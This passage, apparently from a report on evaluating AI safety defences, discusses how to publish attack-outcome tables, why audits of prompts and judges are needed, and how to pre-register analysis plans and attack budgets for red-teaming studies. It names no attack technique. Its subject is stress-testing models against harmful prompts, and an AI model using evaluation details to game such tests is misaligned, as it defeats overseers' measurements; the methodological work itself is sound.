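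MLCommons could leave out the hazard and attack codes, and readers could still calculate an interval for each system's overall gap. Someone might still recognise seeds, which would be a reason to have auditors test the table before release. Evaluators whose prompts are private and whose hazards are less sensitive could release more.

Readers can't find every error from outcomes alone. For example, they can't tell whether a prompt was really harmful, or whether the judge counted a translation as a success. Somebody trustworthy has to read the prompts and responses to check these things, so an outcome table should supplement an audit, not replace it.

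### Fixing the analysis in advance

Even in a complete report, the developer can choose which figure to headline. Hedgerow's relative reduction was 75%, 58%, 54% or 21%, depending on the baseline, the correction and the number of attempts. A developer who chooses after seeing these numbers will be tempted to pick the largest, and readers can't tell how many other figures there were.

In medicine, the remedy is to register the analysis plan before the trial starts. A plan for testing a defence would name the main delta, the number of attempts per prompt, the judge, the source and number of prompts, the statistical test and any rule for stopping early. The developer could still report other analyses, labelled as exploratory. If the plan or the prompts are too sensitive to publish, the developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files. An auditor with access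 to the originals can later recompute the hash, which will not match if anyone has altered them.

Attack research fits this model less well, because a good attacker changes approach after every failure and can't list the prompts in advance. The plan can instead fix the number of queries, the time allowed, what the attackers know about the defence, and when they must stop. Afterwards, the researchers can freeze the final attack and measure it on new prompts, using an analysis they have already chosen.
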